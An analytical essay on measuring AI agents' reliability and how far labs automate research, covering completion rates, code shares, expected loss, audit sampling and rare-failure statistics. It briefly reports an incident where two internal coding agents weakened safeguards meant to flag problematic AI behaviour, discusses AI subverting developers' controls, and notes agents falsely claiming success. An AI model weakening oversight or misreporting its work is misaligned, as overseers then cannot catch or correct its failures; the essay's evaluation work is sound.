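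In the researchers' calculations, restarting at the measured point raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the point a model labeled didn't help. But examining one failure this way takes hundreds of extra runs.

### The share of steps completed

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people check every step of software and computer-use runs. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. If those rates held throughout a long run, about 95% of steps would be correct. These runs averaged 28 steps, and the chance of getting 28 in a row right would be 43%. If each step had the same overall error rate, independent of the step before, that chance would be 25%.

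Many steps after a mistake also look fine individually. In 84% of the failed runs with labels for every step, the last step was correct given the steps before it. Suppose an agent adopts the wrong plan at step 7 of a 70-step task and carries it out perfectly. It has done 69 steps correctly, or 99%, but someone finishing the job can use only the first six. A developer who reports a share of steps should therefore say whether that share includes steps that depend on an uncorrected error.

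The developer should also state how long the tasks are, and should not use a success rate from short tasks to predict performance on long ones. In Zhao's pilot, doing so would have overstated the success rate on long tasks more than threefold. Benchmarks that already repeat their runs could provide better evidence with little extra work by recording how many runs are still correct at a few fixed points and including some tasks at two lengths.

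Splitting a long task into shorter ones may raise the share of steps completed, as it did when Zhao restarted the model halfway through. But Zhao gave the model the correct intermediate result. In real work, someone would have to check that result first, and that checking is part of the work left to people even if the agent then completes every step alone.

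## OpenAI's count of research tasks finished without help

OpenAI has tried to measure how often agents finish the real work that its own researchers give them. It published the results in two *Research acceleration* reports (2026), on September 6 and November 18. By October, agents were completing without human intervention 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March.

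The rate covers only the tasks researchers delegate, so the researchers decide which tasks count. It could have doubled because the agents improved or because researchers learned which tasks to give them.

### How OpenAI counted the tasks

The September report draws on researchers' sessions with coding agents. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Its graph of success over time omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

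Leaving out uncertain cases can change the rate a lot. If $S$ tasks succeed, $F$ fail and $U$ are uncertain, the published rate is $S/(S+F)$, but the true one could be anywhere in this range:

$$\frac{S}{S+F+U} \;\le\; \text{true success rate} \;\le\; \frac{S+U}{S+F+U}$$

With 35 successes, 35 failures and 30 uncertain cases, the published rate is 50% and the true rate is between 35% and 65%. The uncertain tasks are probably not a random sample. It is usually much easier to tell whether a program runs than whether a suggested experiment was a good idea. The published rate therefore over-represents work with checkable results, where agents do best, as METR found when it added tasks that need judgment.

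The classifier may also count silent failures as successes when a researcher accepts a flawed result without comment.

The estimates of human time also introduce error. If they are as rough as METR's, many tasks are in the wrong band, and the real difference between short and long tasks is probably larger than published.

### Success with and without intervention

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures from the November report:

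| Estimated human time | Completed without intervention in March | In October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the figures don't continue the series in the September report. That report counted a task as successful even if a person had helped. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. If that was also true in March, when agents completed 13% of those tasks alone, their success rate including tasks completed with help was more than 26%.

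The stricter count can underestimate saved labour. If a researcher spends 20 minutes redirecting an agent on a six-hour task, the agent has not finished alone, but it may have saved more than five hours. A task that the researcher spent five hours rescuing is counted the same way. Some interventions also don't correct an error at all, as Anthropic's data on interruptions showed.

Success also varied with the type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). A manager deciding what to delegate would find these separate rates much more useful than an average over all research tasks.

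The manager also needs to know how much damage a failure would do. If an agent writes serving code that fails its tests, an engineer may lose an hour. An agent that misses a fault while monitoring a large training run could waste days of expensive computing. So the task with the higher success rate may be the riskier one to leave to an agent.

### How delegation changes the rate

Suppose researchers delegate easy and hard tasks, all of which would take a person about the same time. Between March and October the agent improves, and the researchers respond by giving it more hard tasks:

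| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks delegated | 80 | 60 |
| Success on easy tasks | 50% | 60% |
| Hard tasks delegated | 20 | 140 |
| Success on hard tasks | 10% | 20% |
| Tasks completed | 40 + 2 = 42 | 36 + 28 = 64 |
| Overall success rate | 42% | 32% |

The agent is ten points better on both kinds of task and completes about 50% more tasks, but its overall success rate falls by ten points. With the March mix of tasks, the October agent would have scored 52%. The same reversal made Company X look better than Company Y on California's roads.

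The rate can also rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. A team that delegates only serving-code tasks has a success rate of 25%. If the team starts delegating monitoring too, and it makes up 39% of the delegated tasks, the rate rises to 46%.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs. More monitoring would tend to raise the success rate. But the September report also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower it. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found a similar trend among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share who submitted at least one task that would take a person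 more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026.

Reporting separate rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks partly corrects for the change in task length, but not for a change in the type of work within each band. OpenAI cautions that the figures do not isolate the agents' capability, because researchers may have changed what they assign.

METR's measurements suggest that much of the improvement is real. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 3.8-fold between March and October. On METR's logistic curve, multiplying the horizon by $g$ multiplies the odds of success by $g^{\beta}$. With $\beta$ between 0.8 and 1, success would rise from 23% to about 47–53% on the shorter tasks and from 13% to about 31–37% on the longer ones. OpenAI reported 46% and 35%, so better agents could account for almost all of the increase. The agreement may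 be a coincidence, since METR's tasks are tidier than OpenAI's and several changes in delegation may have cancelled each other out.

OpenAI's and METR's results differ much more in level than in trend. A 46% success rate on tasks of about three hours implies a 50% horizon of just under three hours, while the best recent models have horizons of about a working week on METR's tasks. OpenAI's researchers may give vaguer instructions than METR does, and they can step in before an agent can correct itself.

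OpenAI's figures exclude tasks that researchers keep for themselves. Agents complete 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks delegated to them, but if researchers delegate only half of their tasks of that length, agents complete 23% of the total. The headline of The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) omits the word "delegated", although the article includes it.

Researchers may also delegate work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not free four years of anyone's time, because no one would have spent four years on them.

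### Agent-workdays, lines of code and code changes

OpenAI also reports that in mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. By October the average was 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI.

The August figure counts the time agents spent running, so it doesn't show that they did 76% of the work, or 3.1 days out of every 4.1. An agent that tries and fails to fix a bug for eight hours adds a full workday, and so do four agents that run for two hours each. A faster model would finish the same tasks in fewer agent-workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the related point that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

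Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's release in February 2025. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude's share were exactly 80%, the 20% written by people would be 1.6 times what they merged per day in 2024. Claude's share would have to reach about 94% before people wrote half as much as they used to. Many engineers probably do write less, since one employee had not written any code for about five months, but the 80% figure alone does not show this because the total has grown so much.

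Anthropic says that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by five coding agents in popular open-source projects, along with 5,044 human changes from the same projects and period. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes as for the human ones. About 70% of the fixes to an agent's merged changes came from the same agent, so much of the repair work did not fall to people. But these fixes also count as AI-written code, so an agent that introduces a bug and later fixes it raises AI's share of the code twice.

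Google DeepMind's figure appears to show far less automation. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Both can be true because the first measures how much of the code AI wrote, and the second measures how many changes needed a human. If an engineer chooses between two designs and an agent writes all 300 lines, AI has written 100% of the code, but the change still needed a human.

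Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by how long people would need to do them, so it reflects labour better than a count of tasks or lines of code, but it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

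The figures from all three companies could describe the same week's work. Suppose an engineer works for 40 hours with several agents, and that the week's output would have taken 150 hours by hand:

| What is counted | Invented numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of merged code written by AI | 2,000 of 2,500 | 80% |
| Delegated two-to-four-hour tasks completed without intervention | 6 of 13 | 46% |
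| Work led by AI, in hours people would need | 39 of 150 | 26% |
| Code changes with no human steering or contribution | 3 of 25 | 12% |
| Agent hours per human hour | 124 to 40 | 3.1 |

Of the six delegated tasks that agents finished alone, only three were code changes. The others were jobs such as monitoring a training run. A company could quote the 80% to advertise its progress or the 12% to reassure the public.

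None of the five rows shows the labour saved. Measuring that requires comparing the engineer's 40 hours with the 150 hours the same output would have taken by hand. The engineer was almost four times as productive as without agents if all of that output was worth having, but less than twice as productive if half of it was code that nobody needed.

### The research that agents don't do

OpenAI writes that code output and experiment counts are easy to measure but hard to interpret. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort as automation progresses, and to become the important bottlenecks. This is the $1/(1-s)$ limit on speed-up applied to research. A shortage of computing power could also hold back progress, however well the agents work.

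High-level planning may be one of those tasks. It made up a minimal share of the agents' output in September's data, but OpenAI measured output in tokens, which gives planning very little weight. An agent could choose the next month's experiments in a paragraph and then write 10,000 lines of code to run them. The small share is therefore weak evidence that agents do little of the planning. OpenAI's direct statement that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue is stronger evidence.

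By November the division was less clear. Researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

Anthropic argues that the bottleneck may matter less than critics think. It writes that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that agents are already very good at this. Even if people keep choosing the direction, agents let each researcher direct far more work than before.

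Anthropic also offers some evidence that Claude's judgment is improving. It asked Claude models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off course. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The trend is informative, but the comparison puts the researchers at a disadvantage, as Anthropic acknowledges, because it deliberately picked moments when their choice had room for improvement. An agent could do well on these moments and still make worse choices than people do in ordinary work.

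Checking may be another bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become the constraint at Anthropic. OpenAI had a similar problem in mathematics. On October 6 it released a large set of AI-generated results, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A count of completed manuscripts on October 6 would have included the three with the error.

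The measured speed-up shrinks as the measure gets closer to research progress. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, but its research staff estimated in March that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic thinks that estimate was somewhat too high. According to The Rundown AI, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of this acceleration, though it had no controlled experiment to confirm this. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October, even though AI wrote most of its code.

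These figures cover different months and companies, so they don't form a single series. But doubling a lab's rate of progress is a large change, even if the gain is only a quarter of what one might infer from the volume of code.

### Indicators proposed in March 2026

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that no single number can show how far AI has automated research or what the effects are. They propose 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track together. Several would supply what a completion rate leaves out:

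| Proposed indicator | What it could add |
|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time | Whether checking and repairs use up the time that agents save |
| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | A comparison that doesn't depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate |
| Later reviews of how well oversight worked | How many of the agents' errors got past human reviewers |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether agents influence the choices where mistakes cost most |
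| Incidents in which AI subverts its developers' controls | Rare, serious failures that hardly affect an average |
| Capital share of research spending | How far spending has moved from staff to computing |

Chan and colleagues are especially concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. More capable agents may make fewer errors, which would narrow the gap. But they also produce more work to review, and researchers who no longer write code may become worse at finding mistakes in it. The completion rate could rise whether the gap narrows or widens. A company giving AI a larger role in high-stakes decisions while also finding more defects in AI-generated work would be much more worrying than either change alone.

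The most informative of these measures tend to take a lot of work. The researchers consider staff surveys and headcounts fairly straightforward, but randomised trials and later reviews of oversight take far more effort. Spending is easier to track but can mislead. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day in October, up 62% from September. It said part of such an increase may come from a switch to more expensive models, so a higher capital share would not necessarily mean that agents were doing more of the research.

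Labs have begun to publish some of this information. Anthropic's proposed measurements include how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates computing power. OpenAI's November report estimates where researchers direct their effort, and the company has called on other labs to publish their own indicators. OpenAI has also disclosed serious failures separately from its success rates. According to EconoTimes, an October incident report from the company described two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Two such incidents among thousands of tasks would not visibly change a completion rate.

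Companies are unlikely to publish everything outsiders would need to check their figures. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its October assessment, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Chan and colleagues anticipated this problem and recommended that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. They suggested starting with high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, computing power and capital share.

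## Measures that give weight to the hard remainder

OpenAI's completion rate gives every delegated task of a certain length the same weight, whether a failure wastes an hour of an engineer's time or days of computing. Other measures weight tasks by how long people would need to do them, or by how much damage a failure does. Which of two agents looks better can depend on the weights used.

### One month's work, counted three ways

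Suppose a company has 1,010 tasks a month for an agent. Of these, 900 are routine, such as changing a customer's address, and 100 are hard, such as sorting out a disputed account. The other ten are irreversible approvals, such as releasing a payment. The company can choose between two agents, and for now we assume it knows their true success rates.

| | Routine tasks | Hard tasks | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
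| Tasks per month | 900 | 100 | 10 |
| Human time per task | 10 minutes | 120 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Loss per failure | $20 | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Agent A succeeds | 98% | 30% | 100% |
| Agent B succeeds | 92% | 80% | 80% |

Agent A completes 882 + 30 + 10 = 922 tasks, or 91.3%. Agent B completes 828 + 80 + 8 = 916, or 90.7%, so they nearly tie by number of tasks.

A person would need 9,000 + 12,000 + 20 = 21,020 minutes for the whole month's work. The tasks A completes account for 8,820 + 3,600 + 20 = 12,440 of those minutes, or 59%. Those B completes account for 8,280 + 9,600 + 16 = 17,896 minutes, or 85%, so B is far ahead when tasks are weighted by human time.

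The expected losses reverse the order again:

| | A's failures | A's loss | B's failures | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 18 | $360 | 72 | $1,440 |
| Hard tasks | 70 | $70,000 | 20 | $20,000 |
| Approvals | 0 | $0 | 2 | $100,000 |
| Total | 88 | $70,360 | 94 | $121,440 |

A's lead comes entirely from the approvals, which make up 1% of the tasks and 0.1% of the working time. Without them, B would lose $21,440 and A would lose $70,360.

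The company would do better to use both agents. If A does the routine tasks, B does the hard ones and a careful person spends 20 minutes on the approvals, the expected loss falls to $20,360. METR (2026) describes a published measure by Erol and colleagues that follows the same logic. It is the average, across problems, of the lowest cost of getting a correct answer from any available model or a human expert.

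### Expected loss

Let $N_k$ be the number of tasks in stratum $k$, $p_k$ the agent's success rate there and $c_k$ the failure cost. Then

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_k N_k\,(1-p_k)\,c_k$$

This is a standard formula in risk analysis. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes the same formula for insuring AI agents, multiplying severity, probability and usage. The safety score of Rabanser and colleagues is also a version of it, but it counts the most serious violations only four times as much as the mildest. In the example above, a failed approval costs 2,500 times as much as a failed routine task.

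Many failures do no harm because someone catches them first. *R-BED* (2026) therefore splits the expected loss from a failure into three factors, following earlier work by Srivastava and Sah:

$$P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{harm, given failure}) \times \text{average severity of the harm}$$

Each factor needs its own evidence. An ordinary test can measure how often the agent fails, but measuring the middle factor requires causing failures on purpose and counting how many get past the company's safeguards. If a second person checked B's approvals and stopped nine out of ten bad ones, B's expected loss would fall from $121,440 to $31,440, and B would rank ahead of A even though the agent itself had not improved.

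The cost estimates are usually the least reliable part of the calculation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that tables of past losses will go out of date quickly and will average over very different uses of the same technology. Expected loss also doesn't show how much losses vary from month to month. B would make no approval errors in about one month in nine, but four or more in about one month in eight, which would cost at least $200,000. A large bank could absorb that loss, but a small firm might not survive it.

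### Success by stratum

A simpler approach is to publish the success rate for each stratum and name the worst one. A's worst stratum is the hard tasks, at 30%. B's are the hard tasks and the approvals, both at 80%. This approach requires no agreement about costs, and a manager can see immediately which work to keep away from A. But B scores better even though its expected loss is higher, because an 80% success rate on approvals counts as no worse than 80% on disputed accounts.

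Breakdowns like this are fairly common. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, gave results by industry, occupation, file type and task length. Models did best on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and did worse as tasks got longer.

The evaluator needs the number of attempts in each stratum as well as the number of failures, but often only the developer knows how many attempts there were. In the United States, companies must report self-driving car crashes to the federal government, but not the miles driven or whether a person was driving, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

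### Human time left

To estimate how much labour an agent saves, we have to add the time people spend checking its work to the time they spend repairing it. If checking a task takes $r_k$ and repairing a failed one takes $f_k$, then

$$\text{human time left} = \sum_k N_k\,\bigl[\,r_k + (1-p_k)\,f_k\,\bigr]$$

Patwardhan and colleagues published a calculation of this kind for 220 tasks that took experts 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts, and other experts preferred its work to the human version 39% of the time. But reviewing a result took 109 minutes. If the expert then redid every task where the model hadn't won, the human time per task was

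$$109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 355 \text{ minutes}$$

Counting the few minutes that the model ran reduced the speed-up from 90-fold to 1.12-fold. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, and using it made the work slower.

If failed tasks have to be redone from scratch, delegating saves time only when the agent's success rate is higher than the time it takes to check the work divided by the time it takes to do it by hand. Here that threshold was 109/404, or 27%, and GPT-4o was below it.

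These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the speeds are out of date. The calculation may also have underrated them. When another group of experts re-rated the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they judged only about 29% of those results to be bad or catastrophic. If a company redid only those tasks, which make up at most 18% of the total, the human time would fall to about 180 minutes.

However, the experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of such mistakes. GPT-5 saved about $55 on a task that would have cost $361 by hand. If the reviewer missed one catastrophic mistake in every 1,000 tasks, and each cost $55,000, the saving would disappear.

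The formula's result depends on how long checking takes. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work and finds every failure, and people redo failed tasks from scratch, the work takes them 231 hours a month with agent A and 140 with agent B, compared with 350 by hand. Agent A's success rate on hard tasks is barely above the 25% threshold, so giving it those tasks saves only ten of the 200 hours they take by hand.

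### Silent failures and simultaneous requests for help

The measures so far assume that someone knows which tasks failed. To find silent failures, an auditor can redo a random sample of the tasks that the company has counted as complete. If $M$ tasks count as complete and the auditor finds $f$ errors in a sample of $m$, then

$$\text{silent failures} \approx M \times \frac{f}{m}$$

Suppose the company's log shows 960 tasks completed by Agent A, and an audit of 100 of them finds four errors. About 38 of the 960 are then silent failures, which leaves the 922 real successes. The sample is small, so the true number of silent failures could be from about 11 to 95. The sample would also include only about one of the ten approvals, so the auditor should check all ten and sample the rest.

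Benchmarks can automatically catch failures that a task's own test misses. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) grades every run twice, once with the task's own test and once with a program that looks for seven kinds of failure. It also reports "false success", the share of failed runs in which the agent claims success in its last message.

None of these counts measures when people have to help. If $D(t)$ is the number of tasks that need a person at time $t$, staffing depends on its maximum, $\max_t D(t)$. Agent B's 72 routine failures take 12 hours to fix, which is a small part of one person's job if they are spread over a month. But if an expired password causes all 72 in the same hour, the company needs 12 people to fix them within an hour.

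Call centres use the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability that a caller has to wait, to work out how many staff they need. The formula assumes that calls arrive independently, but requests from stranded robotaxis, for example, do not. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) works out staffing for requests that arrive together, with remote operators for driverless taxis as its example. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers an emergency that halts traffic over a large area in a United States where every car drives itself. The cars could make 147,000 requests at once, while the country would have 19,072 remote drivers.

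| Measure | Data it needs | Main weakness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success by stratum, with the worst one named | Attempts and failures in each stratum | Ignores cost | Breakdowns are published practice; always naming the worst is proposed here |
| Expected loss | The same, plus failure costs | Costs are uncertain, and an average hides bad months | Published |
| Human time left | Checking and repair times | Leaves out harm from errors that reviewers miss | Published for full redoing; separate repair times are proposed here |
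| Silent failures found by audit | A sample of completed tasks, checked independently | Slow, and auditors miss errors too | Published for benchmarks; auditing ordinary work this way is proposed here |
| Peak simultaneous demand for help | The time and length of each request | The worst day may not have happened yet | Published for call centres and driverless cars; proposed here for other agents |

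### The budget at which people become the better buy

Some tasks have no clear point of success. A researcher who tries to make a program faster can always try for a little more, so the useful question is how much improvement a given budget buys. For this kind of work METR proposed the expenditure horizon in July 2026. If $s_A(x)$ is the improvement an agent achieves with a budget of $x$ dollars, and $s_H(x)$ is what people achieve with the same budget, then

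$$\text{expenditure horizon} = \sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

or the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as people.

For example, people might need to spend $2,500 for each 1% of improvement, while an agent finds 1.2% with its first $1,000 and then nothing more, however long it runs. People would need $3,000 to match the agent, so its expenditure horizon is $3,000 and it saves the company $2,000.

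METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate the labour this took, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who said they had spent about 140 hours on six of their records. Those records made training 9.8% faster in total, so each 1% took about 14 hours. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record. After correcting for the model's tendency to underestimate, METR arrived at about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500.

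METR then started six models from the record set in March 2026 and gave each up to about $10,000 for model use and computing. Training times vary by chance, so METR re-ran the promising solutions many times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared in the re-runs. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 gained the most, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%.

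The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best models' changes and thought about 70% of the ideas were good enough to accept. But those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The rejected ideas included ways to stop training at the exact moment it reached the target, which would have little use elsewhere. Counting accepted ideas would therefore have overstated the agents' contribution.

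The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true human cost is probably above $2,500, because METR's estimate leaves out most of the research that inspired the contestants. On the other hand, METR thinks its own set-up wasted money on experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. A cheaper set-up would probably not have raised the horizons much, since the agents had largely run out of good ideas.

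The expenditure horizon works as a measure only if progress is fairly smooth and easy to check. METR compared agents working alone with people working alone, but a researcher with an agent may do better than either. A developer might also have trained its model on the contest used in the test. The Decoder points out that the test leaves out newer models such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. If an agent eventually beats people at every budget, it will have no expenditure horizon, and METR suggests instead comparing the cost of getting the same result from agents and from people.

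### Why rare failures are hard to measure

We have assumed that the company knows each agent's true success rates. If all it knows is that A made no mistakes in ten approvals, its estimate of A's expected loss is much less certain. An agent that fails with probability $p$ gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this 5%:

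$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This approximation, the rule of three, works well above about 30 trials. For ten, the exact bound is 26%. At that failure rate, A's expected loss would be about $130,000 a month on approvals and about $200,000 in total, far more than B's. The agents might also be equally good at approvals. If both failed 10% of the time, each would have a 35% chance of no failures in ten approvals and a 26% chance of two or more.

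Drug regulators have the same problem when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. A's hundreds of successful address changes therefore don't reduce the uncertainty about its approvals. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that when a study reports zero events, readers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If nobody audited the ten approvals, A's perfect record may include undetected failures.

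In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

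without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles by June 2026, close to the 275 million needed for a test that looked impossible in 2016. That distance is enough only if nobody dies. With one death, the test requires about 435 million miles. Waymo also changes its software often, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about the current one.

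Common harms are much easier to measure than rare ones. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a few million miles could be enough to measure injuries and crashes. After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo (2026) found a statistically significant 86% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, so even a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none.

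Testing alone can't show that a system meets the strictest standards. According to Rabanser and colleagues, American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without such a failure. AI agents may need standards just as strict if enough people use them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with a billion people running agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure would happen often.

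### Testing the hard cases more often

A company could build 300 realistic approvals in a test system instead of waiting for them to come up at ten a month. If A gets them all right, its failure rate is probably below 1%, and its expected loss on ten real approvals is below $5,000. To estimate that loss, the company should multiply the failure rate by the ten approvals in a real month, not by the 300 in the test. This step, called reweighting, makes it legitimate to test some cases far more often than they occur.

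Neyman allocation is a standard rule for dividing a fixed number of test runs between strata. To estimate expected loss, it makes the number of runs in stratum $k$ proportional to

$$N_k\,c_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$$

so that more runs go to strata with large potential losses and uncertain results. For Agent B and 1,000 test runs of equal cost, it gives:

| | Routine tasks | Hard tasks | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
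| Runs in proportion to real work | 891 | 99 | 10 |
| Runs under Neyman allocation | 20 | 163 | 817 |

The standard error of B's estimated loss falls from about $63,000 to about $7,700. A test that sampled tasks in proportion to real work would need 67,000 runs to be as precise. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) cites recent research that uses an approximate form of this rule to test language models.

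The rule needs rough success rates, and it badly misallocates test runs if a small pilot finds no failures in a stratum. A's 100% on approvals would make the square root zero, so the rule would give the most expensive stratum no test runs. An evaluator should therefore set a minimum number of runs for every stratum.

Often nobody knows in advance which cases are hard. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) searched for them by computer, varying the names and numbers in school maths problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. Failures were concentrated in very few versions. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the model gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

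Their method runs a small batch, sees which inputs cause failures, shifts the next batch towards similar inputs and repeats. If $P(z)$ is how often input $z$ occurs in the original set and $Q(z)$ is how often the test uses it, each failure on $z$ gets the weight $w(z) = P(z)/Q(z)$. The estimated failure rate over $N$ runs is then

$$\frac{\text{sum of } w(z) \text{ over all failed runs}}{N}$$

A type of problem that makes up 1% of the original set but 50% of the test has a weight of 1/50, so 50 failures on it count as one.

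For a model that fails once in 100,000 runs, ordinary random testing would need about ten million runs to estimate its failure rate to within roughly 10%. Oversampling achieved the same precision with up to 156 times fewer runs. It also distinguished between models that a normal benchmark would treat as equal. On one problem, two models were both more than 99.9% accurate, but one failed 2.4 times as often as the other.

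Kim and colleagues tested only three fairly small models and left out model-problem pairs where failures were too rare to study. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a smaller reduction in the number of samples needed to study harmful answers from language models, with 1,000 reweighted samples giving about the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones.

Oversampling can also give false confidence. If the 300 test approvals are all domestic payments and the agent makes its mistakes on foreign ones, the test will miss them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* warns that an estimate can collapse when the oversampled cases rarely include failures that matter in normal use. Even when the test includes them, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the estimate becomes unstable if a few failures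 carry most of the weight. Evaluators should keep some ordinary random runs in every test and report how many failures each estimate is based on.

### Objections

People will disagree about the weights. A finance director may think a wrongly released payment costs $50,000, while a sales manager thinks the bank will return most of the money. But a plain share of tasks also has weights. They are all equal, so a wrongly released payment counts no more than a wrong address. The company can avoid much of the argument by finding the cost at which the ranking changes. A and B have the same expected loss if a failed approval costs $24,460, so the two managers only have to agree on whether the true cost is above or below that.

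Developers can also choose strata that make their agents look better. A's developer could combine the routine and hard tasks and report 91.2% success on "ordinary work" and 100% on approvals, which would hide its 30% success rate on the hard tasks. A hostile evaluator could instead divide the work into tiny strata, so that some show low success rates by chance. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every kind of task, and the evaluator divides 200 tasks into 20 groups of ten, there is a 77% chance that at least one group will show a success rate of 70% or less.

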